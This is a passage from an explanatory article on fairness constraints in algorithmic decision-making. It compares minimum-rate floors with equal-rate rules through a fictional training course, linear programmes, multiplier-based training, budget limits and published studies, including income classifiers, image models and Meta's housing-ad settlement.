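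The validation set matters because a model can fit its training data too well. In one comparison, a decision tree classified every training example correctly, so its true positive rates were 100% in both groups and Fairlearn's method had no gap to correct. On new people, the gap between groups was 8.8 percentage points. OxonFair set its cut-offs on validation data, which gave a gap of 1.1 points on new people with the same accuracy of 81%. This approach requires the developer to hold back labelled examples from every group, which is hard when a group is small.

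Separate cut-offs also require the city to know each applicant's group when it decides. If the city doesn't, OxonFair can use a second classifier to predict the group and set a cut-off for each predicted group. It sets these cut-offs using rates measured for the true groups in the validation data, so they can allow for wrong predictions. Delaney and colleagues found it useful to add a "don't know" category, with its own cut-off, for people whose group the second classifier could not predict with confidence.

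In a neural network, the developer can merge the two classifiers into one. If s is the network's score for a person, g its estimate of group membership and t the cut-offs, the rule is to make an offer when

s − t · g ≥ 0

Both s and g are weighted sums of the same internal features, so their difference is too, and a single set of weights can replace both. The finished network does not take anyone's group as an input, but it still applies different cut-offs to people who appear to belong to different groups. Delaney and colleagues call this a form of positive discrimination and warn that it may be inappropriate in many settings for legal or ethical reasons.

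### Solving a linear programme

The cut-off search found no better equal-rate policy than 30/30 because it treated everyone in a band alike. A linear programme can split a band by lottery. This is a method for finding the best values of some unknowns when the objective and all the constraints are weighted sums of them. The city has eight unknowns, the probability of an offer in each band of each group. For A, if x₉₀ is the probability of an offer in the 90% band, and so on, the selection rate in percentage points is

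a = 30x₉₀ + 30x₇₀ + 20x₄₀ + 20x₂₀

B's rate and the total value are weighted sums too, but the gap |a − b| isn't, because of the absolute value. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues solve this problem in their court-transport study with a standard device, an extra unknown called a slack variable. For two groups and a penalty of m per point, it looks like this:

maximise value − m × w

subject to −w ≤ a − b ≤ w

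At 60/30 the difference is 30, so w must be at least 30. A larger w would only increase the penalty, so w is exactly 30 in the best solution. The upper bound binds when A is ahead, and the lower bound binds when B is ahead. The court-transport study, which compares each group with the overall average, has one slack variable for each group.

The shortfall version follows in two steps. First replace b with the floor f, which gives −w ≤ a − f ≤ w. This penalizes A for missing the floor in either direction, so it treats the floor as a target. Then delete the upper bound, which was what penalized A for being above f. What remains is w ≥ f − a. With a slack variable s for each group's shortfall, the whole programme is

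maximise value − m × (s_A + s_B)

subject to s_A ≥ f − a, s_B ≥ f − b, s_A ≥ 0, s_B ≥ 0

With a floor of 40% and rates of 60% for A and 30% for B, the first condition requires only that s_A be at least −20. Since s_A also can't be negative, it becomes zero. For B, the bound is 10. If negative values were allowed, the city could earn a reward by raising A's rate further above the floor.

At a weight of 5 per point, the city chooses 40/40 under the gap penalty, at a loss of 100. It admits everyone in B's 40% band, everyone in A's top band, and 100 of the 300 people in A's next band, chosen by lottery. This equal-rate policy is better than 30/30, though it still takes 200 places from A. Under the shortfall penalty, the city chooses 60/40. For the hard forms, it sets the slack variables to zero.

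A floor can also be easier to compute than equality. Precision, the share of offers that go to people who would finish, is a fraction whose top and bottom both depend on the policy, so equal precision is not a linear requirement. A minimum precision of 70% is linear, however, because the city can write it as

offers to people who would finish − 0.7 × all offers ≥ 0

Cotter and colleagues use this rearrangement but caution that meeting the floor on one dataset then predicts precision on new data less reliably.

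The programme needs the number of people of each type and the expected result of each decision for each type. The expected results are usually harder to obtain. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest learning them from past records or a randomised trial. Their upper bounds on trial size are the same with and without a gap penalty on spending, because spending depends only on who gets what, which the office can calculate exactly. A floor on offers has the same advantage, but a floor on court appearances would depend on the estimated effects of the rides. Computing time is rarely a problem. With 1,000 types of people, ten groups and five possible actions, free software found the best policy in one to two seconds. A squared penalty requires a quadratic programme, which is harder to solve.

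The city needs to know people's groups at decision time, because the solution may treat the same band differently in A and B. It could add the condition that each band have the same probability of an offer in both groups. To bring B up to 40%, it would then have to admit the 40% band in both groups. The resulting rates would be 80% in A and 40% in B, with 200 extra offers to A that the minimum doesn't require, and the loss would rise from 20 to 60.

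The effect is much worse for equal rates. One of the best available policies admits everyone in the 90% band, 37.5% of the 20% band by lottery, and nobody in between. Both groups then have a rate of 37.5%, at a loss of 360. The city passes over people with a 70% chance of finishing in favour of people with a 20% chance. It does so because three-quarters of the people in the lowest band belong to B, which makes a low score a substitute for group membership.

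### Training with a multiplier for each group

Cut-offs and linear programmes take the scores as given. The developer can instead change the model itself, by attaching to each group a multiplier that says how much an extra point on that group's rate counts during training. After each round of training, the multiplier changes as follows:

new multiplier = max(0, old multiplier + step × (floor − group's rate))

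With a floor of 40% and a step of 0.15, both multipliers start at zero, and the first round gives rates of 60% for A and 30% for B. B is 10 points short, so its multiplier rises to 1.5. Each extra point for B takes ten offers that each lose the city 0.2, for a total loss of 2. That is more than 1.5, so the second round leaves the rates unchanged and B's multiplier rises to 3. The multiplier is now larger than the loss, and the third round raises B's rate to 40%. B no longer has a shortfall, so its multiplier stops rising. A's multiplier stays at zero because A is always above the floor.

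In effect, this is a linear shortfall penalty whose weight adjusts automatically. The city doesn't need to know its loss in advance, only whether the group is still below the floor.

The procedure doesn't always settle on a single policy. With a floor of 45%, B's multiplier keeps rising until it passes 6, when it becomes worthwhile to admit everyone in the 20% band. B's rate jumps to 100%, the multiplier falls, and the rate drops again. Cotter and colleagues warn that this kind of training may swing between solutions forever. Their remedy is to keep several models and pick one at random for each decision. If the city used the 40% policy eleven times out of twelve and the 100% policy once, B's expected rate would be 45%. They proved that the mixture needs at most one more model than there are constraints, so two floors need at most three models. But an applicant might reasonably object to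 having the model chosen at random.

A group's rate depends on a count of people past the cut-off, and a tiny change to a model usually moves nobody across it. The usual training methods follow small improvements, so they don't work on the rate directly. They do work on a smooth approximation of the count, but the model may then satisfy the approximation and miss the actual floor. Cotter and colleagues therefore use the approximation to adjust the model and the true count to adjust the multipliers.

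Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, found a way to do this with almost any existing training software. It only has to accept a separate cost for each possible mistake on each training example. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Convert the current multipliers into costs for accepting or rejecting each person in the training data.
2. Train an ordinary classifier to minimise the total cost.
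3. Measure how far its rates violate the constraints.
4. Raise the multipliers on the constraints that it violates, keeping their total below a cap.

The result is again a random mixture of the classifiers from every round. A higher cap enforces the constraints more tightly, but doubling it can quadruple the number of rounds.

The two objectives change the costs differently. For equal selection rates in two groups of the same size, the method lowers the cost of accepting someone in B and raises the cost of accepting someone in A by the same amount. A floor also fits the method's general form, but its multiplier lowers the cost of accepting people in the group below the floor and leaves the other group's costs unchanged. For bounded group loss, which caps each group's average error, Agarwal and colleagues need only one weight per group. A higher multiplier for a group makes its errors count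 for more, so the developer can use any software that accepts weighted examples.

Both multiplier methods need group membership for the training data but not at decision time. Labels are needed to measure a rate only if that rate depends on the true outcome. Cotter and colleagues point out that the developer can measure selection rates, and so check a floor on them, using a large set of unlabelled people. The city could train its model on past students and check the floor on all its residents. This is useful because the people it admitted in the past may be very different from those it now has to consider.

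Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, adjust a neural network's outputs as well as its training. They add a final layer that replaces each batch of outputs with the closest batch that satisfies the constraints. If the batches are small, forcing each one to comply would distort the outputs too much. The system therefore updates a multiplier during use, raising it after batches with too large a gap and lowering it after batches with a small one. Over many batches, the average gap falls to the permitted level.

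Troxell and colleagues designed the method to limit gaps between groups, but the layer accepts any linear inequality, including a floor. Unlike the other multiplier methods, it requires each person's group in every batch. It also applies the constraint to average scores, and two groups with the same average can have very different shares above a cut-off. A city that wants to guarantee a selection rate would therefore still have to check the final offers.

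### When no policy meets the floor

If places are unlimited, the city can always equalize selection rates by admitting everyone or nobody. Tossing a coin for each applicant would equalize true positive rates, false positive rates and accuracy as well. The city can also always meet a floor on the selection rate or the true positive rate by admitting everyone.

A floor on accuracy may be impossible to meet. The most accurate policy with the city's scores is 60/30, which makes the right decision for 76% of A and 78% of B, and no cut-off or lottery can raise either figure to 80%. The city can easily equalize accuracy, however, by extending offers to B's 40% band, which lowers accuracy for B to 76%, the same as for A. Agarwal and colleagues note that, for systems that predict numbers, a cap on each group's average error may likewise be impossible to meet, while a requirement that predictions be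 independent of group can always be met.

Two requirements can also conflict even when each can be met alone. In B, the city must admit the whole 40% band to admit 70% of the people who would finish, and it then admits 20% of those who wouldn't. Without better scores, it can't reach a 70% true positive rate and keep the false positive rate to 10%.

Software handles an impossible floor in different ways:

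- OxonFair returns the cut-offs that come closest to satisfying the constraint, so the user has to compare the actual rates with the floor.
- A linear programme with a hard floor has no solution, and the solver reports this. With a shortfall penalty there is always a solution, and the slack variables show how far below the floor each group remains.
- Multipliers keep rising until they reach their cap, and training may end with the floor still unmet. Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm for bounded group loss therefore checks the final model and returns nothing if it fails.

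Whichever method the city uses, it should check for such a failure. It can find the highest floor that the scores allow by replacing f with an unknown and maximising it, which gives 76% for accuracy. The city can then choose openly between lowering the floor and paying for better data. An equal-rate constraint gives no such warning, because some policy always satisfies it, however poor the scores are.

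Exact equality causes a different problem in training. Cotter and colleagues can bound the multipliers if some model meets every constraint with room to spare. Admitting everyone meets a 40% floor with 60 points to spare. No model can meet a zero-gap constraint with room to spare, so they recommend allowing a small gap.

### Why the best policies are cut-offs

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, studied yes-or-no decisions that depend on an uncertain yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a person will finish a course. They proved that if the institution may use a different rule for each group, every policy on the Pareto frontier applies one cut-off per group to the probability of success, however the developer builds the system. The result holds for any fairness score that is a single number calculated from the groups' average benefits, such as a gap, the lowest average or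 a shortfall.

A swap shows why. Suppose the city admits 50 people from B's 40% band while rejecting 50 from its 70% band. If it exchanges them, B's selection rate stays the same and the total value rises by 30. Any rule that skips over people in this way can be improved by a similar exchange, until only a cut-off is left. (When many people have the same score, as in the city's wide bands, the institution may still need a lottery among those at the cut-off.)

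The best policy sometimes accepts people below the cut-off and rejects those above it. This can happen when a positive decision benefits some people on average and harms others, but not when fairness concerns selection rates, because every acceptance then counts equally. In Wilms and Heitz's example, a treatment is worth +1 to a patient who has the disease and −1 to one who doesn't. The provider gains 1 from treating a sick patient and loses 0.5 from treating a healthy one.

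Suppose one group benefits more from the treatment, and the provider wants to equalize the average benefits. The provider can lower that group's average by turning some of its patients away. If the provider rejects a patient with a 60% chance of having the disease, the group loses 0.2 units of expected benefit and the provider loses 0.4, or 2 for each unit removed. If the patient has a 95% chance, the group loses 0.9 units and the provider loses 0.925, or about 1 per unit. The provider therefore loses less for the same reduction in benefit by refusing treatment to the patients who need it most. In Wilms and Heitz's simulated population, the best policies for any gap below 0.18 refused treatment to these patients in one of the two groups.

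The same reasoning suggests that floors are much safer. To meet a floor at the lowest loss, an institution accepts the people for whom

value to the institution + k × benefit to the person > 0

where k is zero if the group is already above the floor and positive otherwise. If people with a higher chance of success also benefit more, both terms rise with that chance, so the best rule always accepts those above a cut-off. Under an equality constraint, k can be negative for the better-off group, because the institution may need to reduce that group's benefit. The sum can then fall as the chance of success rises, which reverses the rule.

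A floor on a group's average benefit could still require the city to accept the applicants least likely to finish the course first, if they benefited most from it. This might happen if the applicants most likely to finish would have done better in jobs they gave up to attend, while those least likely to finish had no such jobs to lose. OxonFair would not find this policy, because it searches only rules that accept people above a cut-off. That restriction makes no difference for floors on selection rates or true positive rates.

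The theorem covers one fairness score at a time, so it doesn't apply to equalized odds, which constrains two rates. It also assumes that the institution knows each person's probability of success. But finding the frontier takes less information than making the decisions. An auditor needs only the number of people at each probability in each group, which the city's table of four bands contains, and can then measure how far an existing system is from the best available tradeoff.

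Removing group membership from the data doesn't necessarily remove group-specific cut-offs. Wilms and Heitz examined a training method by Liu and Vicente that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year without access to the protected attribute. When they set it to produce a smaller gap in selection rates, it in effect lowered the cut-off for one group and raised it for the other, though less sharply than an explicit rule would have. This was possible because the other features contained enough information to tell the groups apart. Wilms and Heitz expect other methods that search for the best tradeoffs to behave the same way, but have shown it only in this case.

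## When places or money are limited

If the city has unlimited places, it can raise B's selection rate to 40% and leave A's at 60%. But if it has only 900 places, the number its preferred 60/30 policy uses, every extra place for someone in B has to come from someone in A. This removes much of the objection to cutting A's rate, because the cut now helps B. It also means that the city can promise a minimum rate without having enough places to meet it.

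### Which floors are possible

The city can meet a floor only if it has enough places to bring every group up to it:

sum over groups of (group size × floor) ≤ number of places

If A and B have the same floor, it can be at most 900 ÷ 2,000 = 45%. Groups can also have different floors. The need-based floors of 24% for A and 40% for B would take 240 + 400 = 640 places and leave 260 for the city to award as it likes.

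This condition applies to selection rates. A floor on the true positive rate takes more places than the number of finishers it covers, because the city can't tell exactly who would finish. Of the 1,000 people who would finish the course, a 70% floor covers 700, well below the 900 places available. But with its four score bands, the city would have to admit about 514 people in A and 400 in B, or 914 in total, to reach 70% in both groups. With 900 places, the highest rate both groups can reach is about 69%.

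### The course with 900 places

The decision-maker's loss is still (a − 60)² + (b − 30)², but now a + b can't exceed 90.

| Rule | Policy with unlimited places (A/B) | Loss | Policy with 900 places (A/B) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of 40% | 60/40 | 100 | 50/40 | 200 |
| Floor of 45% | 60/45 | 225 | 45/45 | 450 |
| Floor of 50% | 60/50 | 400 | Impossible | – |
| Equal rates | 45/45 | 450 | 45/45 | 450 |

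The limit doubles the loss from each floor that is still possible, because the city now turns away good candidates in A as well as accepting weaker ones in B. The limit doesn't change the result of equal rates, which already used 900 places. A 45% floor leads to the same policy as equal rates. With a 40% floor, A keeps 50 places that would go to B under equal rates.

The limit also raises the weight needed under a linear shortfall penalty, but not under a linear gap penalty. Without the limit, the city reaches the 40% floor at a shortfall weight of 20. With it, the city needs a weight of 40, because each point for B is taken from A and brings a loss in both groups. The gap penalty still produces equal rates at a weight of 30, because moving one point from A to B doubles the loss but also narrows the gap by two points instead of one.

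If officials set a 50% floor anyway, a linear shortfall penalty gives the city no reason to go past 50/40, because each further point for B puts A a point below the floor and the total shortfall stays at 10 points. A squared penalty with a high weight moves the city close to 45/45, because two shortfalls of 5 points add up to a smaller penalty than one of 10. An official who expects the supply to fall should therefore decide in advance how the groups will share a shortfall. With 700 places, for example, even a 40% floor is impossible. Equal rates are possible at any supply, but they don't guarantee any particular level.

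### Why the highest floor produces equality

The match at 45% is an example of a general result. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024) proved in *Resource-Constrained Fairness* that levelling up as far as a fixed supply allows leaves every group with equal harm. Their coauthors included Mittelstadt and Russell, who had earlier criticized levelling down.

The institution tries to minimize the harm in the worst-off group. The harm could be the share of a group that the institution rejects, or the share of the group's cancers that a hospital misses. The best policy uses every place, because the institution can give any leftover places to the worst-off group. If another group is still better off, the institution can improve the policy by moving places from that group to the worst-off one until the harms are equal.

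The proof holds only if giving a group another place always reduces that group's harm. This isn't the case if only 400 people in B want to take the course. B's rate then can't go above 40%, and the city can give the other 500 places to A without making anyone in B worse off.

The result also applies only to the highest possible floor. With a lower floor, the city can stop earlier, as it does at 50/40. The theorem shows that when resources are scarce, raising the worst-off group's rate as high as possible requires equal rates, but raising it to a chosen minimum may not.

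On this account, cutting A's rate is no longer levelling down if B receives the places, but leaving places empty is. A 30/30 policy would equalise the rates but leave 300 of the 900 places unused, so Mittelstadt and colleagues' original objection applies to it in full.

Equality can still mean several things. With 900 places and the city's four score bands, each of these objectives leads to a different policy:

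| Objective | Policy (A/B) | Finishers in A | Finishers in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most finishers | 60/30 | 480 | 240 | 720 |
| Floor of 40% on selection rates | 50/40 | 410 | 280 | 690 |
| Highest possible true positive rate in both groups | 51/39 | 415 | 277 | 692 |
| Highest possible selection rate in both groups | 45/45 | 375 | 290 | 665 |
| Highest possible share of each group that gets a place and finishes | 36/54 | 309 | 309 | 618 |

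The last three rows all level up as far as possible, yet B's selection rate ranges from 39% to 54%. Choosing which rate to use matters more here than choosing between a 40% floor and equal selection rates.

### How the loss depends on the supply

The loss from equal rates can be large at one level of supply and zero at another. The city's score bands show why.

| Places | Most finishers possible | Finishers with equal selection rates | Finishers lost |
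|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 510 | 510 | 0 |
| 900 | 720 | 665 | 55 |
| 1,200 | 840 | 800 | 40 |
| 1,600 | 920 | 920 | 0 |

The loss from requiring equal rates is largest at 900 places, the number the city would fill if places were unlimited. With 600 places, both groups have enough strong candidates to fill an equal share. With 1,600, the city has already admitted everyone with a reasonable chance of finishing, and the remaining candidates in both groups are equally unlikely to finish.

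Goethals and colleagues explain this pattern with swaps. When supply is fixed, any change of policy means rejecting some people and accepting the same number of others, and each swap loses at most one success. The number of swaps can't exceed the number of places, the number of rejections, or the size of the smallest group. Few successes are therefore lost when there are very few places, when nearly everyone gets one, or when one group is very small.

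They measured the loss on six datasets at every selection rate from 1% to 100%. The figures below are average losses in precision, in percentage points.

| Data and predicted outcome | People with that outcome | Loss with equal selection rates | Loss with equal true positive rates | Where the loss was highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census: high income | 24% | 2.5 | 0.9 | Low selection rates |
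| Compas: low risk of reoffending | 52% | 2.6 | 1.4 | Low |
| Dutch census: prestigious job | 48% | 2.8 | 0.7 | Medium |
| Law students: passing the bar exam | 89% | 0.5 | 0.3 | High |
| Celebrity photos: wearing earrings | 21% | 6.9 | 0.9 | Low |
| Skin images: cancer | 14% | 0.1 | 0.0 | Low |

In all of these datasets except Compas, the loss was highest when the share of people selected was near the share who have the outcome, which is roughly the share a model would select without a limit. Precision can fall sharply when there are few places, because a few bad swaps then affect a large part of the total. An institution should therefore calculate the loss for the number of places it has, since it can't learn much about that loss from these averages or from a result at a standard cut-off.

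Equal true positive rates usually led to a smaller loss than equal selection rates because they required fewer swaps. In the city's figures, the loss was 28 finishers instead of 55. But equal true positive rates can lead to the larger loss if the model is much less accurate for one group, because the institution may then have to find fewer qualified people in the other group as well.

A low loss from fairness can mean that the model is poor at picking out the best candidates. When Goethals and colleagues added random errors to everyone's census data, the loss fell because the model became worse at this in both groups. When they added errors only to the disadvantaged group's data, the loss rose. They also tested three established methods for reducing gaps and found that the gap in selection rates varied widely with the cut-off. A developer who trains a fair system for one budget therefore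 needs to check it again when the budget changes.

The institution can also try to add places, which may be politically easier than taking them from a group that already has them. With 100 more places, the city could choose 60/40 and take none from A. If it only wanted to keep the number of finishers at the original 720, it would need about 43 more places with a 40% floor and about 122 more with equal rates.

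Raising a small group's selection rate to match everyone else's takes few extra places. If a minority makes up 10% of the population and the institution selects 20% of people overall, it needs at most about 11% more places to do this without lowering the majority's rate. There is no similarly low limit for equalizing true positive rates, because with a bad enough model the institution might have to select everyone in the disadvantaged group.

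### When an institution knows less about one group

Differences in how much is known about each group matter more when places or money are scarce. A city looking for gifted children may have detailed records from one school and hardly any from another. If it has only a few places, nearly all of the places may go to pupils at the first school, even if both schools have the same number of gifted pupils.

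Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, studied the effects of fairness rules when resources are limited. Their version of maximin, which they call max-min fairness, raises the lowest group rate, where a group's rate is the share of its members who both receive the resource and have the outcome the institution wants. For the city, that is the share who get a place and finish, so the rule leads to the 36/54 policy.

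They proved that this rule makes the shares equal under three assumptions:

- There is enough of the resource for fewer than half of the population.
- It is scarce enough that every group could always gain from more of it.
- The institution can adjust its decisions separately for each group.

If the outcome is also equally common in every group, max-min fairness gives the same policy as the best one with equal true positive rates. Otherwise, requiring equal true positive rates gives more to the group where the outcome is more common. That is why the city gives A a rate of 51% under one rule and 36% under the other.

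Their main result is that when a model can identify more high-probability people in one group than in the other, max-min fairness gives the group with less informative predictions a selection rate at least as high as the other group's. Equal opportunity does the same if the outcome is equally common in both groups.

In a hypothetical case, a hospital has 100 specialist appointments for two groups of 1,000 people, and 100 people in each group have a disease. Using good records for group 1, the hospital can identify 100 people who each have a 50% chance of having it. The hospital has no useful records for group 2, so everyone in that group appears to have a 10% chance.

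| Rule | Appointments (group 1/group 2) | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Most cases found | 100/0 | 50 |
| Floor of 30 appointments for each group | 70/30 | 38 |
| Equal appointments | 50/50 | 30 |
| Max-min fairness or equal opportunity | 17/83 | 17 |

To find as many cases in group 2 as in group 1, the hospital has to give group 2 five times as many appointments, and it finds only a third of the cases it could have found. Bachmat and Livni Navon show that this kind of loss has no general limit. A floor on appointments, by contrast, limits the loss. It moves at most 30 appointments, and the hospital can move the least promising ones, so it still finds at least 70% of the cases it could have found. A floor on cases found would be less safe, because guaranteeing eight cases in each group would take 80 appointments for group 2 alone.

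Two proposed compromises are proportional fairness and achievable equal opportunity. Proportional fairness maximises the product of the groups' success rates, adjusted for group size, which discourages any rate near zero but also rewards a higher total. With two groups of equal size, it achieves at least half of the maximum possible successes, apart from any error in the predicted chances. Achievable equal opportunity compares each group's successes with the number it would have if it received all the available places or money. With two groups, this also achieves at least half of the maximum.

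In the hospital's case, both rules split the appointments evenly between the two groups. The hospital then finds 25 of the 50 cases it could have found in group 1 by giving that group every appointment, and 5 of the 10 it could have found in group 2 the same way. These guarantees are mathematical, and the paper illustrates them with simulated scores rather than real decisions. Neither rule sets a particular minimum for any group. I think guaranteeing a minimum number of appointments would be easier to explain to patients, and the hospital could use some of those appointments to learn more about group 2.

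### Paying for rides to court

A limited budget raises the same problem when helping people in one group costs more. In the Santa Clara County example, a client who misses a court date may face arrest and weeks or months in jail. In the 2024 version of their study of the county's public defender's office, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues replaced their 2021 figures with ones based on 65,193 court dates from 2017 to 2023.

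The study used the records from 2017 to 2020 to estimate each later client's chance of appearing in court without help, based on factors such as age, type of offence, past attendance and distance from the courthouse. It assumed that everyone who got a ride from the hypothetical programme would attend, and that rides would cost $5 per mile in each direction.

To get the most people to court, the office ranks clients by

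(chance of appearing with a ride − chance without one) ÷ cost of the ride

and works down the list until the money runs out. A client who lives one mile away costs $10 and a client four miles away costs $40. If they are equally likely to miss court, the nearer one ranks four times as high. With $50,000 a year, the office would spend an average of $6.86 per white client and $4.54 per Vietnamese client, though nothing in the ranking favours white clients directly.

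To find out how people would balance spending against attendance, researchers asked 297 American adults to pick one of five ways to divide a $50,000 budget in an invented place. The adults were chosen to resemble the population in sex, age and ethnicity. The place had 5,000 Black and 5,000 white clients, and the Black clients lived farther away on average. Without a ride, each client had a 75% chance of appearing.

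The great majority of respondents would accept fewer appearances in return for more spending on Black clients, but they disagreed widely about how much more. On average, Democrats and Republicans both favored close to equal spending, though opinions varied widely within each party. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues take this as evidence against imposing a fixed rule such as equal spending without asking the people concerned.

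The survey doesn't show whether respondents wanted a smaller gap or a higher minimum, because with two equal groups and a fixed budget, moving money to the group with less does both until spending is equal. The respondents were also members of the public choosing for an imaginary county, not clients who might need a ride.

The researchers then simulated a programme for 1,000 white and Vietnamese clients with an average budget of $5 per client. The office could offer a ride, a transit voucher or nothing, and learned from the results as it went. Under one learning method, it spent $1.64 per Vietnamese client when it aimed only to increase appearances, and $2.79 with a mild gap penalty. The penalty also narrowed the difference from the $5 average by about a dollar under two other methods.

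### What a spending floor would have changed

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues didn't test a floor, so the following comparison is a separate calculation based on their simulation. It assumes that the office spends its whole budget and gives Vietnamese clients no more than the floor requires.

| Rule | Average spending per Vietnamese client |
|---|---|
| Appearances only (from the study) | $1.64 |
| Gap penalty (from the study) | $2.79 |
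| Floor of $2 (calculated) | $2 |
| Floor of $4 (calculated) | $4 |
| Floor of $5 (calculated) | $5, the same as equal spending |
| Floor of $6 (calculated) | Impossible for both groups |

A floor can help a group more or less than a gap penalty, depending on where the floor is set. A $2 floor helps Vietnamese clients less than the study's penalty did, and a $4 floor helps them more.

If the office spends everything and there are two groups, the gap penalty is equivalent to a shortfall penalty with a floor of $5 and a suitably adjusted weight. Average spending per client is then fixed at $5, so the amount by which one group is below $5 determines how far the other is above it. A floor below $5 differs because the office can meet it while spending is still unequal.

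The published figures don't show how many appearances would be lost under each floor, so a further calculation illustrates this with invented ride costs. It uses the survey's 10,000 clients and $50,000. In this example, 1,250 white clients and 500 Black clients need $20 rides, and the next cheapest rides cost $30 for white clients and $40 for Black clients. Each ride adds a quarter of an appearance on average, because three-quarters of the clients would have come anyway.

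| Rule | Spending per client (white/Black) | Rides (white/Black) | Extra appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most appearances | $8/$2 | 1,750/500 | 563 |
| Spending floor of $4 | $6/$4 | 1,417/750 | 542 |
| Equal spending | $5/$5 | 1,250/875 | 531 |
| Floor of 1,000 rides for each group | $4/$6 | 1,000/1,000 | 500 |

The $4 floor doubles spending on Black clients and reduces appearances by about 21, while equal spending reduces them by about 31. With these prices, a linear gap penalty can't be relied on to stop at $4. Every dollar moved loses the same number of appearances until spending is equal, so a weight high enough to justify moving the first dollar justifies moving them all. The penalty starts to favor equal spending at a weight of about 5.2 appearances per dollar of gap.

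Even equal spending leaves Black clients with fewer rides. The office can afford a floor of at most 1,000 rides for each group, which requires spending more on Black clients than on white ones. The choice between a floor on spending and a floor on rides would matter even if money were plentiful. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues point out that equal spending may make no sense once the office can give everyone a ride. A spending floor could then still show a shortfall for clients who live near the courthouse, only because their rides are cheap.

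## What happened when the objectives were tested

The city and its training course are fictional, and most of the comparisons so far are calculations. Researchers have also tested these objectives on census records, images and credit scores. Starting in 2023, a rule much like an equal-rate constraint governed part of the system that decides which Facebook users see housing ads.

### Income predictions for men and women

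Mittelstadt and colleagues used the Adult data, US census records that researchers use to train classifiers to predict who has a high income. Fewer than a quarter of the people in the data have one. A positive decision is only a prediction of high income. It stands in for a decision to give someone a loan or a job, but nobody received either. Without a fairness objective, the classifier made positive decisions for women at a much lower rate than for men.

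The researchers first ran the beginner's example from the Fairlearn package, which trains decision trees with the multiplier method of Agarwal and colleagues. They ran it once each to equalize selection rates, true positive rates and true negative rates (the share of people without a high income whom the classifier correctly marks as such). Each run narrowed the gap between men and women by raising the lower rate and reducing the higher one. Men's rates fell in the first two runs and women's in the third. A method from IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit behaved the same way, but some of that toolkit's other examples failed to narrow the gap even on their training data.

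The test let the trees grow to ten levels, instead of the four in Fairlearn's example, so that the model could treat men and women differently. This affects how widely the result applies, because a simpler model may be unable to lower one group's rate without changing the other's. An equal-rate constraint may then raise both groups' rates or lower both.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave each group its own cut-off and looked for the most accurate classifiers, first at each size of gap between the groups and then at each minimum selection rate. The men's selection rate kept falling as the researchers tightened the limit on the gap. When they raised the minimum instead, the women's rate rose until it matched the men's, and then both rose together. True negative rates followed the same pattern with more noise. The researchers report similar behaviour for true positive rates, but they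 had fewer than ten points to plot because the data included so few high earners.

They also compared three ways of giving women more positive decisions. Each has a counterpart among the city's policies.

| Rule | Women's selection rate | Men's selection rate | Overall accuracy | City's counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | Rises | Falls | Middle | 45/45 |
| Minimum set at the women's rate under the first rule | Rises by the same amount | Unchanged | Highest | 60/45 |
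| Minimum set at the men's original rate | Rises to the men's rate | Unchanged | Lowest | 60/60 |

Equalizing rates only by raising the lower group's rate usually reduced accuracy more than raising one group's rate and lowering the other's. But women did exactly as well under the minimum-rate rule as under the equal-rate rule, and the minimum-rate rule was more accurate because the classifier didn't have to reject men it would otherwise have accepted. Accuracy for men fell only under the equal-rate rule.

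How much accuracy a classifier loses by levelling up also depends on the data. In Adult, rejecting everyone and accepting everyone both treat men and women equally, but rejecting everyone is right for more than three-quarters of people and accepting everyone for fewer than a quarter. A developer who wants both equality and accuracy therefore has a reason to choose low rates. High rates would probably be more accurate where most people have the positive outcome, as with the law students in Goethals and colleagues' study, 89% of whom passed the bar exam.

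The results of the second experiment come from the training set because, according to the researchers, testing on new people would have added noise and made the curves harder to read. This is a reasonable way to show how the two objectives differ, but it doesn't show how well a minimum set on one sample would hold in another. The researchers also published mostly curves rather than numbers, so the experiment is better evidence of which way each objective moves the rates than of how much it reduces accuracy.

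A more recent test on different data found the same contrast. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 500,000 loan applicants from American credit records and gave steadily more weight to fairness. Both of their objectives lowered the cut-off for Black applicants, the worse-off group. The cut-off for white applicants stayed near 600 points when the aim was to help the worse-off group, but rose to about 700 when it was to close the gap.

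### Image classifiers that got worse for everyone

A developer can also narrow a gap by making a system worse for every group. Dominik Zietlow and colleagues documented this in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022). According to a summary by Mittelstadt and colleagues, the study examined published methods for equalizing error rates in image recognition, and most of them improved equal opportunity by lowering the average true positive rate in every group, across a range of tasks.

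The cause was partly a mistake in how developers chose their models. None of the published methods had measured error rates on images the model had not seen. Like the decision tree in Delaney and colleagues' comparison, a large image model can fit its training data perfectly, which leaves no gap between groups for a fairness method to correct. If the gap on new images then shrinks, it is probably because the method has made the model worse overall.

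Suppose a scanner finds 90% of cases in one group and 80% in another, and a fairness method changes these rates to 70% and 68%. The gap falls from ten points to two, but both groups are worse off. A minimum true positive rate of 80% for each group would allow the original model but not the changed one. A minimum of 65% would allow both, so it would not rule out the decline.

A floor wouldn't have prevented the original mistake, however. A model that labels every training image correctly appears to meet any floor, so a developer who checks only those images would learn nothing about the rates on new ones. The study is also from 2022 and tested even older methods, so it is better evidence that this mistake can happen than of how image models perform today. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* also identifies cases beyond images where constraints meant to improve fairness leave some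 subgroups significantly worse off.

### The rule for Meta's housing ads

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, alleging that its housing advertising system discriminated against Facebook users by race, sex and other characteristics. The two sides settled at once. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's overview of *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum then available, and built a Variance Reduction System to reduce disparities in who sees these ads. Meta denied any wrongdoing in the settlement agreement (U.S. Department of Justice, 2022).

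The system compares the people who see an ad with its eligible audience. That audience consists of everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta in the past 30 days. Suppose that these people saw a million ads in that time, and that women accounted for 600,000 of those views and men for 400,000. Women's eligible share is then 60%. If a housing ad gets 700 views from women and 300 from men, women's actual share is 70%. The settlement measures the difference as

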